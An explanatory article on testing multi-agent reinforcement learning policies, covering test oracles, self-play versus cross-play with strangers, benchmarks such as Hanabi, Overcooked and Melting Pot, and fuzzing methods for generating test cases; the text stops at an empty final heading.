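# How testing multi-agent reinforcement learning differs from testing a single agent

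## Policies, test cases and oracles

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The program, or agent, acts in an environment (usually a simulator, at least at first) and receives a numerical score as it goes. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment, where they may be teammates, opponents or something in between. Its uses include traffic-signal control, task allocation among warehouse robots and financial trading (Wang and Xie, 2026, *FairTest*).

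Training produces a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. The policy is usually a neural network, and developers cannot tell from the network's weights how it will behave in a situation it has not met, so they test it by running it in situations they choose and judging what happens. The result of a run depends on the situation and the agent's policy, and when there are several agents, it also depends on the other agents' policies. Most of the differences between multi-agent and single-agent testing follow from this added dependence.

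### A test of one agent

At every step, the environment is in some state, which is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent receives a complete or partial observation of the state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. An episode is a series of these steps from a starting state to an end point, such as a crash or a time limit. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source testing tool of the same name, uses a spacecraft landing as its running example. The agent observes its position, angle and angular velocity, and whether its legs touch the ground. It can fire the main engine or one of two side thrusters, or do nothing, and it earns reward for landing in the target area.

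The standard mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a tuple ⟨S, A, R, P, γ, S_init⟩. S is the set of states, A the set of actions, and S_init the set of states in which an episode can start. The transition function P determines the next state from the current state and action, often with some randomness, and the reward function R gives the reward for that step. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent that receives rewards r_0, r_1, r_2 and so on has a return of r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. "Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state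 depends only on the current state and action.

A high return does not guarantee acceptable behaviour. If the spacecraft's reward puts too much weight on landing fast, a policy can score well and still hit the ground at speed. So a test usually needs a standard of its own, and Betten and colleagues supply a compact way of writing one down. A test case is a pair x = (s_0, key), where s_0 is a starting state and the key is the random seed, the number from which the simulator generates all its chance events. Executing the test, written exec(x, π), means starting the environment in s_0, letting the policy π act, and recording every state, action and reward in a trajectory. A failure criterion TC takes the trajectory and returns 1 for a failure or 0 for a pass. The test oracle, the procedure that settles whether a run passed or failed, puts these together:

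O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π))

In their own experiments, on four small Atari-style games, they counted a run as a failure if the game ended within its first ten steps. They also had each policy take its most probable action every time, so the same x and π always give the same verdict and anyone can replay a failure.

A failed test counts against a policy only if some other behaviour would have passed it. A spacecraft that starts one metre above the ground at full speed will crash under any policy, so the crash is not evidence about the policy. Betten and colleagues call a test case solvable if some sequence of actions passes it. They ran each candidate with a set of well-trained policies and confirmed it as solvable if at least one policy passed. This confirmed between about 40% and 90% of candidates, depending on the game and on how they generated the candidates, and they suspect that many of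 the rest were impossible. The check can miss solvable cases, because every policy in the set can fail a hard but solvable test.

### Adding a second agent

With several agents, the Markov decision process becomes a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Liu and Tang, 2023) defines it as the tuple ⟨N, S, A¹, …, Aᴺ, R¹, …, Rᴺ, p, γ⟩, where N is the number of agents and each agent i has its own set of actions Aⁱ and its own reward function Rⁱ. The transition function p and every reward function take the actions of all the agents as input, so an agent's action alone does not determine its reward.

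A small Markov game illustrates the effect on testing. Two robots reach a doorway from opposite sides at the same time. Each chooses Go or Wait without seeing the other's choice, and the episode ends after one step. They share a reward of +4 if exactly one goes, 0 if both wait, and −10 if both go and collide.

| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes** | −10 | +4 |
| **Robot 1 waits** | +4 | 0 |

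Suppose robot 1's policy is to always go, and a collision counts as a failure. The policy passes and the pair earns 4 if the partner waits, but it fails and the pair loses 10 if the partner also goes. Both runs have the same starting state, seed and policy under test, so O(x, π), as defined for one agent, no longer has a definite value.

With another argument added, a run becomes exec(x, π_i, π_-i), where π_i is the policy of agent i and π_-i stands for the policies of all the other agents, its co-players. The tester has to choose π_-i before the run, as with s_0 and the key, so the co-players are part of the test case even though the notation lists them separately. If the whole team is under test, there are no co-players and the run is exec(x, π), where π is the joint policy, meaning all the agents' policies taken together. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement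 Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) tests the trained team as a unit, so its test cases consist only of a starting state.

If the co-players have stopped learning and act only on the current state, they can be treated as part of the environment. Their behaviour folds into the transition and reward functions, leaving agent i with an ordinary Markov decision process that any single-agent tool can test. But every choice of co-players gives a different process. Suppose robot 2 goes with probability q. Going then earns robot 1 an average of 4(1 − q) − 10q = 4 − 14q, while waiting earns 4q, so Go is the better action when q is below 2/9 and Wait is better when q is above it. A tester who uses a partner with q = 0.1 will find that always going is the right policy (2.6 on average, against 0.4 for waiting), while a tester who uses a partner with q = 0.5 will find the same policy badly wrong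 (−3 against 2). Both can have carried out single-agent testing correctly and still disagree, because they tested the policy with different partners.

Solvability is also harder to define. Suppose robot 2 chooses its action by tossing a fair coin, the key determines the result, and a run passes only if the pair earns +4. Robot 1 has an action that passes for either result, so both test cases are solvable by the definition above. But if robot 1 cannot see the coin and always takes the same action in the same situation, it will fail one of them. A single agent with a partial view of its surroundings can also have this problem, but it is the normal situation for agents that choose at the same moment.

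### One reward for each agent

A single-agent run produces one total reward, whereas a run of a Markov game produces one per agent. In Wang and Xie's example, three predators chase a prey, and each predator's reward at each step is minus its distance from the prey. If two predators close in while the third lags far behind, two of the totals stay near zero and the third is heavily negative. The tester can't judge whether the chase went well without deciding whose total counts or how to combine the totals.

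How much that decision matters depends on how the agents' reward functions relate. In a cooperative setting, every agent has the same reward function, as the two robots do at the doorway, so one number is enough for all of them. In a competitive setting, one side's gain is the other side's loss; with two players, R¹ = −R². In a mixed setting, the agents' rewards agree in some outcomes and conflict in others. The doorway example would be mixed if both robots received a large penalty for colliding but each got a bonus for going first. The predators are a borderline case, since they have separate rewards but training maximises the sum.

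Agents also differ in how they were trained, and the terminology is inconsistent. In centralised training with decentralised execution, which Zhou and colleagues describe as the typical approach to cooperation, agents learn with information about the whole system, but afterwards each acts only on its own observations. In fully decentralised training, an agent learns only from its own observations and treats the others as part of the environment. Gross, Betten and Spieker use "centralised" more narrowly, for agents that all act through one shared network. All these regimes produce policies that can act separately, so a tester can run a policy with unfamiliar partners (cross-play) instead of the ones it trained with (self-play), which is not possible with a single agent because it has no partners.

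### Oracles, policies and programs

"Oracle" has a different meaning in game theory. A best-response oracle takes the other players' policies and returns the policy that earns the most reward against them, whereas a test oracle returns a pass or a failure. If robot 2 tosses a fair coin, for example, the best-response oracle would return Wait. Someone testing a game-playing policy may well want a best-response oracle to build a strong opponent and a test oracle to judge the match.

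A trained policy is also distinct from the program that trained it, which is ordinary software and can contain bugs. *Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) presents an oracle for testing the training program. The oracle generates random reward functions, each favouring particular actions in particular states, and trains an agent on each. It then measures how closely the agent's actions comply with what the reward favours. If compliance fails to rise during training, or collapses after levelling off, the oracle labels the program "Buggy". The result applies only to the program and doesn't establish whether any particular policy is fit for use.

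A faulty training program can still produce a good policy, so a good policy does not show that the program is sound. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) corrupted the data passing between the environment and the training program on four simulated single-agent control tasks. For instance, they set rewards to zero, repeated old observations or falsely signalled the end of an episode. In 728 of the corrupted runs, the learning curve triggered no alarm, and 723 of the resulting policies scored no more than three standard deviations below policies from clean runs. Testing the policy would therefore have exposed almost none of these faults. The experiments used one training algorithm and three random seeds, so the exact proportion may not carry over to other tasks.

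Such faults can occur in more places in multi-agent software, because agents that take turns or drop out early require extra bookkeeping. In one real case that Gou and Lu collected, a version of the Tianshou library discarded the rewards an agent earned while its opponent was moving. In another, a training program for a StarCraft-based benchmark learned from filler steps recorded for agents that were already dead. Policy testing begins after training, when the weights are fixed and the training program is no longer involved.

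### The state of research

*Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, 2026), a review in the *Journal of Systems and Software*, analyses 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025. The field is young, with 57% of the studies dating from 2023 and 2024. The review sorts techniques by what they test for, how they generate tests, which oracle they use and how they measure whether the testing was thorough enough. It finds that current research focuses on single agents, and on robustness and safety. Few methods test multi-agent systems. Wang and Xie overstate this when they call MASTest, which looks for diverse failures of a team, the only one. The related work in *Gimitest* includes RTCA, a 2023 method that disturbs the observations of a team's most critical agents, and Melting Pot, which tests how well agents generalise to unseen situations.

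Gimitest accepts both single-agent and multi-agent environments. It hooks into the functions that common simulators use to reset the environment and to advance it by a step, so a tester can change conditions or check results at either point. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues note that the goals and methods of testing vary between single-agent and multi-agent environments, but they do not explain how. One of their two multi-agent demonstrations has the form of a single-agent test. It varies the amounts of food and poison in Waterworld, where agents hunt for food and avoid poison, and records the reward collected.

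The paper's other demonstration, on the board game Connect Four, has the same problem as the doorway, because the win rate alone does not separate the two players' mistakes. The test places player 1's first disc in each of the seven columns, numbered 0 to 6, and records how often the trained player 2 wins. Player 2 always won after openings in columns 0, 3, 4 and 6, and lost after the rest. In a single-agent test, these results would mean that player 2 has a weakness in three columns. But Connect Four is a solved game, and with perfect play the first player wins after opening in the centre column, column 3, so player 2's wins there must be due to a mistake by player 1. After openings in columns 1 and 5, perfect play wins for the second player, so player 2's own mistakes caused those losses.

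## Testing goals for one policy, a team and a policy among strangers

With one trained agent, it is clear what is being tested because the environment contains only one policy. With several agents, the same runs can test different things. When player 2 won at Connect Four after a centre opening, player 2 passed and player 1 failed. The game was also evidence that the pair had not learned perfect play.

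So the tester has to choose the policy under test first, and that choice limits what the tester can conclude from a pass. Five choices are common.

| Policy under test | A pass supports the claim that | It does not support the claim that |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed team | these policies cope together in the tested situations | any member would cope with a different partner |
| One member among unfamiliar partners | the policy works with partners like those in the test | it works with partners of other kinds |
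| One player against any opponent | none of the opponents tried could beat it | no stronger opponent exists |
| A whole population | its members do well on average in the tested mix of agents | every member does well, or the average would hold in another mix |
| Agents that keep learning | the current versions behave acceptably | later versions will |

Testing a fixed team differs from testing its members, as the doorway example in the previous section shows. The two tests are easy to confuse because both can use the same environment, weights and reward.

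### The doorway in self-play and cross-play

Suppose two developers each train a pair of robots for the doorway, with the same rewards as before. In team A, robot 1 learns to go first and robot 2 learns to wait. In team B, the roles are reversed. The table gives the score for every combination.

| | A's robot 2 (waits) | B's robot 2 (goes) |
|---|---|---|
| **A's robot 1 (goes)** | +4 | −10 |
| **B's robot 1 (waits)** | 0 | +4 |

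Each team scores +4 in self-play, the most the game allows. For cross-play, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, average the two ways of mixing a pair of teams:

XP(π_A, π_B) = ½ [J(π_A¹, π_B²) + J(π_B¹, π_A²)]

J is the expected return, and the superscripts give the robot's number. Here the result is ½(−10 + 0) = −5. The gap between the self-play average and the cross-play average, 9 points in this case, is the usual measure of how much agents depend on the partners they trained with.

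Self-play testing of team A cannot reveal the −5, because robot 1 goes and robot 2 waits in every run, whatever the seed. Team A has no defect to find, since both teams play optimally and the coordination failure comes from combining them.

Self-play and cross-play can also rank policies differently. Suppose nothing tells the robots apart, so both must follow the same rule. Their best rule is to go with probability 2/9, which earns them 8/9 of a point on average. Separate developers could all arrive at this rule, so it earns the same score in both tests. That score is about three points worse than team A's in self-play, but almost six points better than a mixture of A and B gets in cross-play.

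Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents to work with partners they have never trained with. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ask which learning rule independent designers should all adopt if they can agree on nothing else. In their simplest example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine, but a stranger cannot know which, and a random guess among them scores 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one that strangers can identify. Other-Play, the paper's training method, finds it by randomly relabelling the interchangeable parts of the game for each agent, so that no agent can rely on an arbitrary choice.

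### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints about colour or rank and try to play each colour's cards in order, scoring at most 25 points. The game ends after three mistakes.

Hu and colleagues compared four versions of SAD, at the time the best reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi. They tested SAD alone, with Other-Play, with an auxiliary task (predicting which cards are playable), and with both. For each version they trained twelve agents, using three random seeds for each of four network designs, and had every pair play 10,000 games.

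| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD + both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by at most 0.16 points, while the cross-play scores differ by almost 20. A tester who saw only the self-play scores would judge the four methods equivalent. The low cross-play scores came largely from private codes. For example, one SAD agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

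Twenty members of a board-game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The sample is small, but the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on 2. People did badly with the self-play agent even though it had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only by random seed.

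A method that does well in cross-play can score lower in self-play, as in the doorway example. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents score 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play. The paper's own method, at a level that uses no conventions, scores 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play. On these scores, Other-Play is the better choice for a complete team trained together, and off-belief learning is better for a single agent that will play with agents from other training runs.

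### Overcooked

Overcooked is a video game about cooks in a cramped kitchen. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simple version to test how well agents work with people. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it for a shared reward of 20.

The researchers recorded people playing together in five kitchen layouts and trained a network to imitate them. They then trained some agents in self-play, some with a population of other agents, and some with the imitation network. Sixty online participants each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The type of agent had a significant effect on reward (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), and agents trained with the imitation network did best overall. They did best in three layouts and roughly matched the best alternative in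 the other two.

In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually relied on everyone circulating in one direction, and they kept colliding with people who went the other way until the person gave in. The agents' disadvantage was smaller with real people than with a simulated person. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people learned how the agents behaved and worked around it. If so, a person's score with an agent partly measures how well the person adapts to the agent.

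A self-play agent may also fail with a new partner because the partner leads it into situations it never saw in training, even if their conventions don't clash. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain their results. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested it in *OvercookedV2* by training ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten with extra starting states, which they collected by running agents in mixed pairs and saving every tenth state. The agents still trained only with their own partners, so they could not develop shared conventions.

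| Layout | Ordinary self-play training: self-play / cross-play | With extra starting states: self-play / cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

In the two remaining layouts, ordinary agents already scored within 2 points as much with strangers as with their own partners. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states causes most of the gap and that the original Overcooked is unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. The conclusion fits Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank from 61 points to 8, but it is too strong for Coordination Ring, where the cross-play score doubled but a gap of 71 points remained out of 118.

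A toy game in the same paper requires no conventions between partners. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any button, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the animal determines whether the number is odd or even, so Bob can identify the animal without knowing her habits. Yet the ten pairs that trained in self-play failed when they exchanged partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice tended to light. A Bob who trained with a randomly acting Alice was right with all ten Alices.

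Low cross-play scores can therefore need different remedies. More varied starting states would have fixed the problem with the Bobs, but they would not help at the doorway, which has only one state. The revised benchmark, OvercookedV2, hides information from some players so that familiarity with many states is no longer enough. Some of its layouts have no good fixed convention, so the agents have to work out a protocol during the episode. Existing methods, including Other-Play, performed poorly on many of these layouts.

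Average scores also hide rare failures. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) uses small Overcooked tests in which the right response is obvious. For example, the agent has to pick up a plate from a counter, get out of the way of a partner carrying soup, or take over the work when its partner stops moving. The score is the share of successes over 50 runs of each test. No agent trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%, whereas a hand-designed planning agent scored 86% on tests with unusual states and 95% on tests with unusual partners.

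When Knott and colleagues started training episodes from states that had occurred in human games, the agents did better on these tests, but their average reward with 20 simulated partners stayed the same or fell. A developer who looked only at average reward would have rejected a change that made the agents more robust. The tests have a limitation too, because they leave out situations in which the right response depends on what the partner prefers. Knott and colleagues found few such situations in Overcooked, but in the doorway example the right response always depends on the partner's preference.

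### Choosing the strangers

Testers who claim that a policy works with unfamiliar partners can only test it with a sample of them. The easiest sample to produce is a set of agents from the same training program with different random seeds. Real unfamiliar partners would more likely come from different companies, each with its own implementation.

Wolski and colleagues tested whether it matters if an agent's partner comes from the same implementation of Other-Play or a different one. They created 22 implementations by varying details such as network type and learning-rate schedule, and trained eight agents with each. They discarded eleven implementations whose agents played too poorly even in self-play. For the rest, the average score in Yokai, a cooperative game, was 4.89 when agents from the same implementation played together and 4.85 when agents from different ones did.

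This is good evidence for the easy-to-run test, within limits. The experiment covered one game and one method for zero-shot coordination, and one team wrote all the variants. Independent developers might differ in ways that the team didn't think to vary. They might also choose different learning algorithms. Testing for that requires inter-algorithm cross-play, which *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lists as a separate measure alongside ordinary cross-play.

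Other recent evaluations use a fixed set of partners that the agent never meets in training. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) selects 12 such partners for each layout and runs five episodes with each partner in each of the agent's two roles, for a total of 120 episodes per layout. Swapping roles is sensible because a tester who tried only one mixed pair at the doorway could report either −10 or 0, depending on which robot came from team A.

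Even a varied set of training partners can leave out an ordinary kind of person. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had trained with a pool of skilled partners that used different techniques but all made onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions and made the soup worthless. The standard response is to widen the pool, but according to *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), this often fails to produce reliable cooperation with new partners. Their alternative blocks off some states during training, which exposes the agent to a wide range of imperfect partner behaviour.

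### Teams that always stay together

If a developer's robots only ever work with each other, their performance with strangers is irrelevant. Hu and colleagues treat teams that train and work together as a different problem from zero-shot coordination. If a warehouse uses only team A, with each robot in its own role and its weights frozen, the −10 cannot occur. Insisting on good cross-play would even do harm if it led the developer to replace team A, which earns 4, with the cautious rule, which earns 0.89. The team tests by Gross, Betten and Spieker suit a fixed team like this.

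But the reply holds only if the developer replaces the whole team at once and keeps everyone else out. A team can stop being fixed without anyone intending it. Suppose the developer retrains the pair, happens to get team B, and installs the update on robot 2 a day before robot 1. During that day, both robots go and they collide, even though both teams passed every self-play test. The reply also fails if there is a second supplier, a replacement robot or a person in the doorway.

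Cross-play can also provide indirect evidence about a fixed team. If its members fail with strangers because they have seen too few states, a dropped box could make them fail for the same reason. Testing the team with dropped boxes checks this more directly.

### Opponents and populations

Self-play is a better guide in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, because an opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that has prepared for perfect play. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small decision trees. In the competitive one, the agent assumes the human will make the move that is worst for it, so it expects 3 points, and it gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, the agent assumes the human will make the best move, so it expects 8 points, but it gets 1 when the human makes a mistake.

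For this reason, a tester can in principle make a claim about every opponent at once in a two-player zero-sum game. To do so, the tester has to estimate the policy's exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent could gain. Wins against chosen opponents support only a claim about those opponents. Neither result implies that the policy would make a good teammate.

Sometimes the product being tested is a whole population of agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and does not know whether they will be a small minority or the majority on the road. The proportion may also change from day to day, and good performance in one mix of traffic may not carry over to another.

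Melting Pot is a collection of 21 multi-agent games with about 85 test scenarios. Each scenario combines a game that the tested agents know with background agents that they have never met. The score is the average return of the m agents under test:

score = (1/m) Σ E[R_i], summed over the agents under test

The expectation is over random draws from the tested population for those m places and from the background population for the others. The tested agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode, where they often have to fit in with local conventions. A third mode, universalization, fills every place with copies of one policy. If A's robot 1 could also take robot 2's side of the doorway, it would score −10 in this mode, because both copies would go.

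Leibo and colleagues found that some agents did well in training but badly in test scenarios. In Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, agents trained to maximise the group's reward did as well in self-play as agents trained to maximise their own, but came closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had learned only to cooperate, so background agents that refused to cooperate could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, where someone has to clean a river so that berries will grow, only the agents trained on group reward did significantly better than random.

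Melting Pot also penalises specialists, by design. It draws agents independently from the population, so a group may not include one of each kind. In a chemistry game, one population did well in self-play but had low universalization scores because some members relied on others to do a particular part of the work. Such reliance is a weakness in a fleet of interchangeable cars, but it may be a good division of labour in a fixed team with assigned roles, where Melting Pot would penalise behaviour that users want.

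### Levels of testing for software agents

Software engineers were testing multi-agent programs before learned policies were common, and they have their own way of dividing up the work. In a doctoral thesis on the subject, Nguyen distinguishes five levels:

- Unit testing covers the parts of one agent, such as its goals, plans and rules.
- Agent testing covers the assembled agent and its ability to reach its goals.
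- Integration testing covers the interaction of agents with each other and with shared resources.
- System testing covers the whole system in its target environment, including properties that emerge from the interaction.
- Acceptance testing checks, in the customer's own environment and with the customer taking part, that the system meets the customer's goals.

A learned policy does not fit the lower levels well, because a neural network has no separate plan or rule with a specification that a unit test could check. The software around the network does have parts that can be tested, but testing them reveals little about the policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the levels to agents built on language models, gives a unit test for an agent that reviews medical recommendations. The test replaces the language model with a fixed reply, "REJECT: dosage exceeds safe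 limit", and checks that the agent's verdict is to reject. This is a reasonable test of the code that reads the reply, but it would pass however bad the model's medical judgement was.

Agent testing is also difficult because, as Nguyen notes, an agent that works correctly alone can fail in a group. The reverse also happens. Some policies can't be judged alone at all. Robot 1's choice at the doorway, for example, is neither right nor wrong without a robot 2. Programmers often supply mock agents, which are simple stand-ins for the real partners. With learned policies, choosing the stand-ins amounts to choosing the co-players.

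Integration tests usually look for violations of a communication protocol, and many of the tools work by intercepting messages. Agents that learned to coordinate by watching each other's movements send no messages for these tools to intercept. *Testing Self-Organizing Multiagent Systems* (Nascimento, Lucena and colleagues, 2019) describes a related problem with simulated street lights, whose neural networks had evolved to save energy while keeping pedestrians' routes lit. One light may fail because of what another light did earlier, so inspecting only the failed light may not reveal the cause.

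They therefore begin with global tests of energy use and completed journeys, and examine individual lights if a global test fails. If the global tests pass, they infer that the basic local functions work too. That inference is doubtful for a learned team, because neighbouring lights can compensate for one that does nothing. Inferring that the system works from tests of its parts is no easier. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2021) observes that there is no clear way to combine component tests into a test of the system.

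System and acceptance tests fit learned policies better because they check behaviour and don't depend on how the agents work inside. Testers still have to decide which people and other agents will be present. An acceptance test with the customer's current staff and robots supports a claim only about that group, and the claim may not hold once the customer hires someone new.

### Agents that keep learning

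All these tests assume that the policy doesn't change after testing. Some agents, such as certain pricing algorithms, keep learning in use, so a pass applies only to the version tested. Co-players may also keep learning, which can make a policy unsuitable even if it stays the same.

An agent with memory and frozen weights is easier to test. It can adjust to a partner during an episode, but it starts each episode in the same state, so a tester can cover the adjustment by making the episodes long enough.

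Nguyen proposes continuous testing for agents that do change. A tester agent keeps generating and running new test cases, while a network of monitoring agents watches the system for violations. This can catch a deterioration soon after it begins, but it can't rule one out in advance. To assess future versions, testers have to test the learning process itself, by letting many copies of the agent learn alongside different co-players and judging the resulting policies. A pass would still cover only the co-players and the length of learning that they tried.

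## Choosing test cases: states, disturbances and co-players

Once testers have decided whose policy to test, they need situations to run it in. Even a small simulator has far more combinations of starting state and seed than anyone can run. Most methods for choosing among them come from single-agent research. They work almost unchanged for a fixed team, because the tester can treat the joint policy as one large policy. If the co-players can vary, the tester has to choose them too.

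### Generating cases for one agent

Random testing is the simplest method. The tester draws starting states at random, runs the policy from each and records the failures. If the draws match the conditions of use, the share of failures also estimates how often the policy will fail in practice. But random testing is slow when failures are rare. If a policy fails once in 10,000 episodes, the tester needs about 10,000 episodes to find one failure, and a realistic driving simulator may run only a few thousand a day.

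Fuzzing uses the runs more selectively. In ordinary software testing, a fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs and builds on the alterations that look promising. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, adapted the idea to policies. Their fuzzer repeats four steps:

1. Pick a starting state from a pool, favouring states where a small change makes a large difference to the total reward.
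2. Change it slightly and check that the result is still realistic.
3. Run the policy from the changed state, and record the case if the run ends in a crash.
4. Otherwise, add the changed state to the pool if the run earned less reward than before or passed through an unfamiliar sequence of states.

To measure how unfamiliar a state sequence is, the fuzzer fits a probability model (a Gaussian mixture) to the sequences already observed. A sequence that has low probability under the model counts as "fresh".

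MDPFuzz changes only the starting state, because changing the state mid-run would break the continuity between one moment and the next. It looks for crashes and ignores odd actions that don't lead to one. To justify ignoring those actions, Pang and colleagues forced a driving policy's steering hard left or right at random moments in ten-second runs. When they did this in 1% of the frames, no run ended in a collision. Even at 50%, only 11.5% of runs did, because the policy usually recovered. Changing the starting state alone produced 164 collisions. Across five models, one of them a multi-agent policy, MDPFuzz found 598 crashes in 12-hour runs.

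STARLA, a method by Zolfagharian and colleagues, searches over whole episodes with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of episodes and repeatedly alters and combines the best of them. It combines two episodes by joining the beginning of one to the end of the other at a point where their states are similar. A machine-learning model predicts which episodes are likely to contain a fault, and the search favours those episodes.

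Indago, by Biagiola and Tonella, predicts which environment configurations are likely to make an agent fail and runs the agent only on those, skipping most candidates. Its predictions come from a classifier trained on the configurations the agent met during training and whether it failed in each. How many runs this avoids depends on how well old failures predict new ones. Pang and colleagues argue that an earlier predictor of this kind is limited in its ability to find new types of crash because it relies on training data.

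### How the generators compare

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares five fuzzers and random testing on three single-agent tasks. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to climb a hill. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot walks over rough ground. CARLA is a detailed city-driving simulator. Each method had 12 hours per task. A crash counted only if a second, independently trained policy completed the same case. The table gives the average number of crashes over five repetitions.

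| Method | How it chooses cases | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | at random | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | mutates promising starting states | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | searches for crashes with different behaviour | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | generates cases with a diffusion model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | favours cases that a network finds novel | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
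| SeqDivFuzz | stops runs that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks, mainly because it is fast. On BipedalWalker it ran about 445,000 cases, while SeqDivFuzz ran about 7,400. In CARLA, where every run is slow, guidance helped more. About 15% of MDPFuzz's cases ended in a crash, compared with 7% for random testing. However, MDPFuzz's results varied so much between repetitions that five repetitions are too few to establish the size of its lead.

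*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) reports that MDPFuzz found more faults in most cases without the probability model that guides its search for fresh sequences. That search may therefore not explain the fuzzer's success. Kang and colleagues cite this result as their reason for using an updated version.

Crash counts also overstate how much a tester has learned. Kang and colleagues counted two crashes as different if the starting state or the path differed at all. When they grouped the CARLA crashes by behaviour, MDPFuzz's 291 fell into 2 groups, while G-Model's 188 fell into about 10. The methods also rarely found crashes from the same starting seeds, so a policy that survives one fuzzer may still fail under another.

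Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot on the crashes from each fuzzer and then ran all six methods again. SeqDivFuzz had supplied only 85 crashes, but after retraining on them, every method found between 2% and 80% fewer crashes than before. After retraining on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz itself found 41.5% fewer, but MDPFuzz found 30.7% more, an increase that a developer would have missed by retesting only with QDFuzz.

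The comparison leaves out methods for testing multi-agent policies because their aims and measures differ too much from counting one agent's crashes. No equivalent ranking exists for tests of teams.

### What several agents add

Four agents with five actions each have 5⁴ = 625 possible joint actions at every step, and 390,625 possible sequences over two steps. Testing a fixed team does not require trying them all, because trained policies that always take their most probable action select one joint action in each situation. The number of possible joint actions matters when something else determines some of the actions, such as a fault in one agent, a deliberate disturbance or an unfamiliar co-player.

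Disturbing a team also involves more choices than disturbing a single agent. Besides deciding what to disturb and when, the tester must decide which agents to disturb. With four agents, there are 15 possible groups to disturb, from any single agent to the whole team, and the group can change from one step to the next.

The number of possible line-ups of co-players grows in the same way. If each of three co-players can come from any of ten suppliers, there are 1,000 line-ups for every starting state. The co-players may be simple scripts, trained partners, people or, in a competitive game, opponents trained to win.

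Recorded co-players can't react to the policy being tested, so replaying them can give misleading results, even though recordings are easy to use and perfectly repeatable. Suppose a driver once slowed down to let a merging car in, and a tester replays that driver's speeds against a new version of the merging policy that arrives a second later. The recorded car slows down too early, speeds up again and hits the merging car, whereas a real driver would have seen it and waited. Replay can also hide a failure. If the new version cuts in more sharply, a real driver might swerve into the next lane, while the recorded car carries straight on.

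In the notation of the first section, a replay fixes the co-players' actions, while exec(x, π_i, π_-i) fixes the policies that choose those actions. The two tests give the same result only while the policy under test behaves as it did in the recording. Replay therefore works well for reproducing a known failure of the same policy, but poorly for comparing two versions of a policy.

The same problem affects the single-agent generators. STARLA's joined episodes are less reliable when a co-player has memory, because the co-player's next action may depend on what happened before the join. Indago's training record is also harder to interpret, because an early failure may have occurred only because a teammate had not yet learned its job. Such a failure is weak evidence of how the agent will do with a competent teammate.

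### Disturbing the agents that matter most

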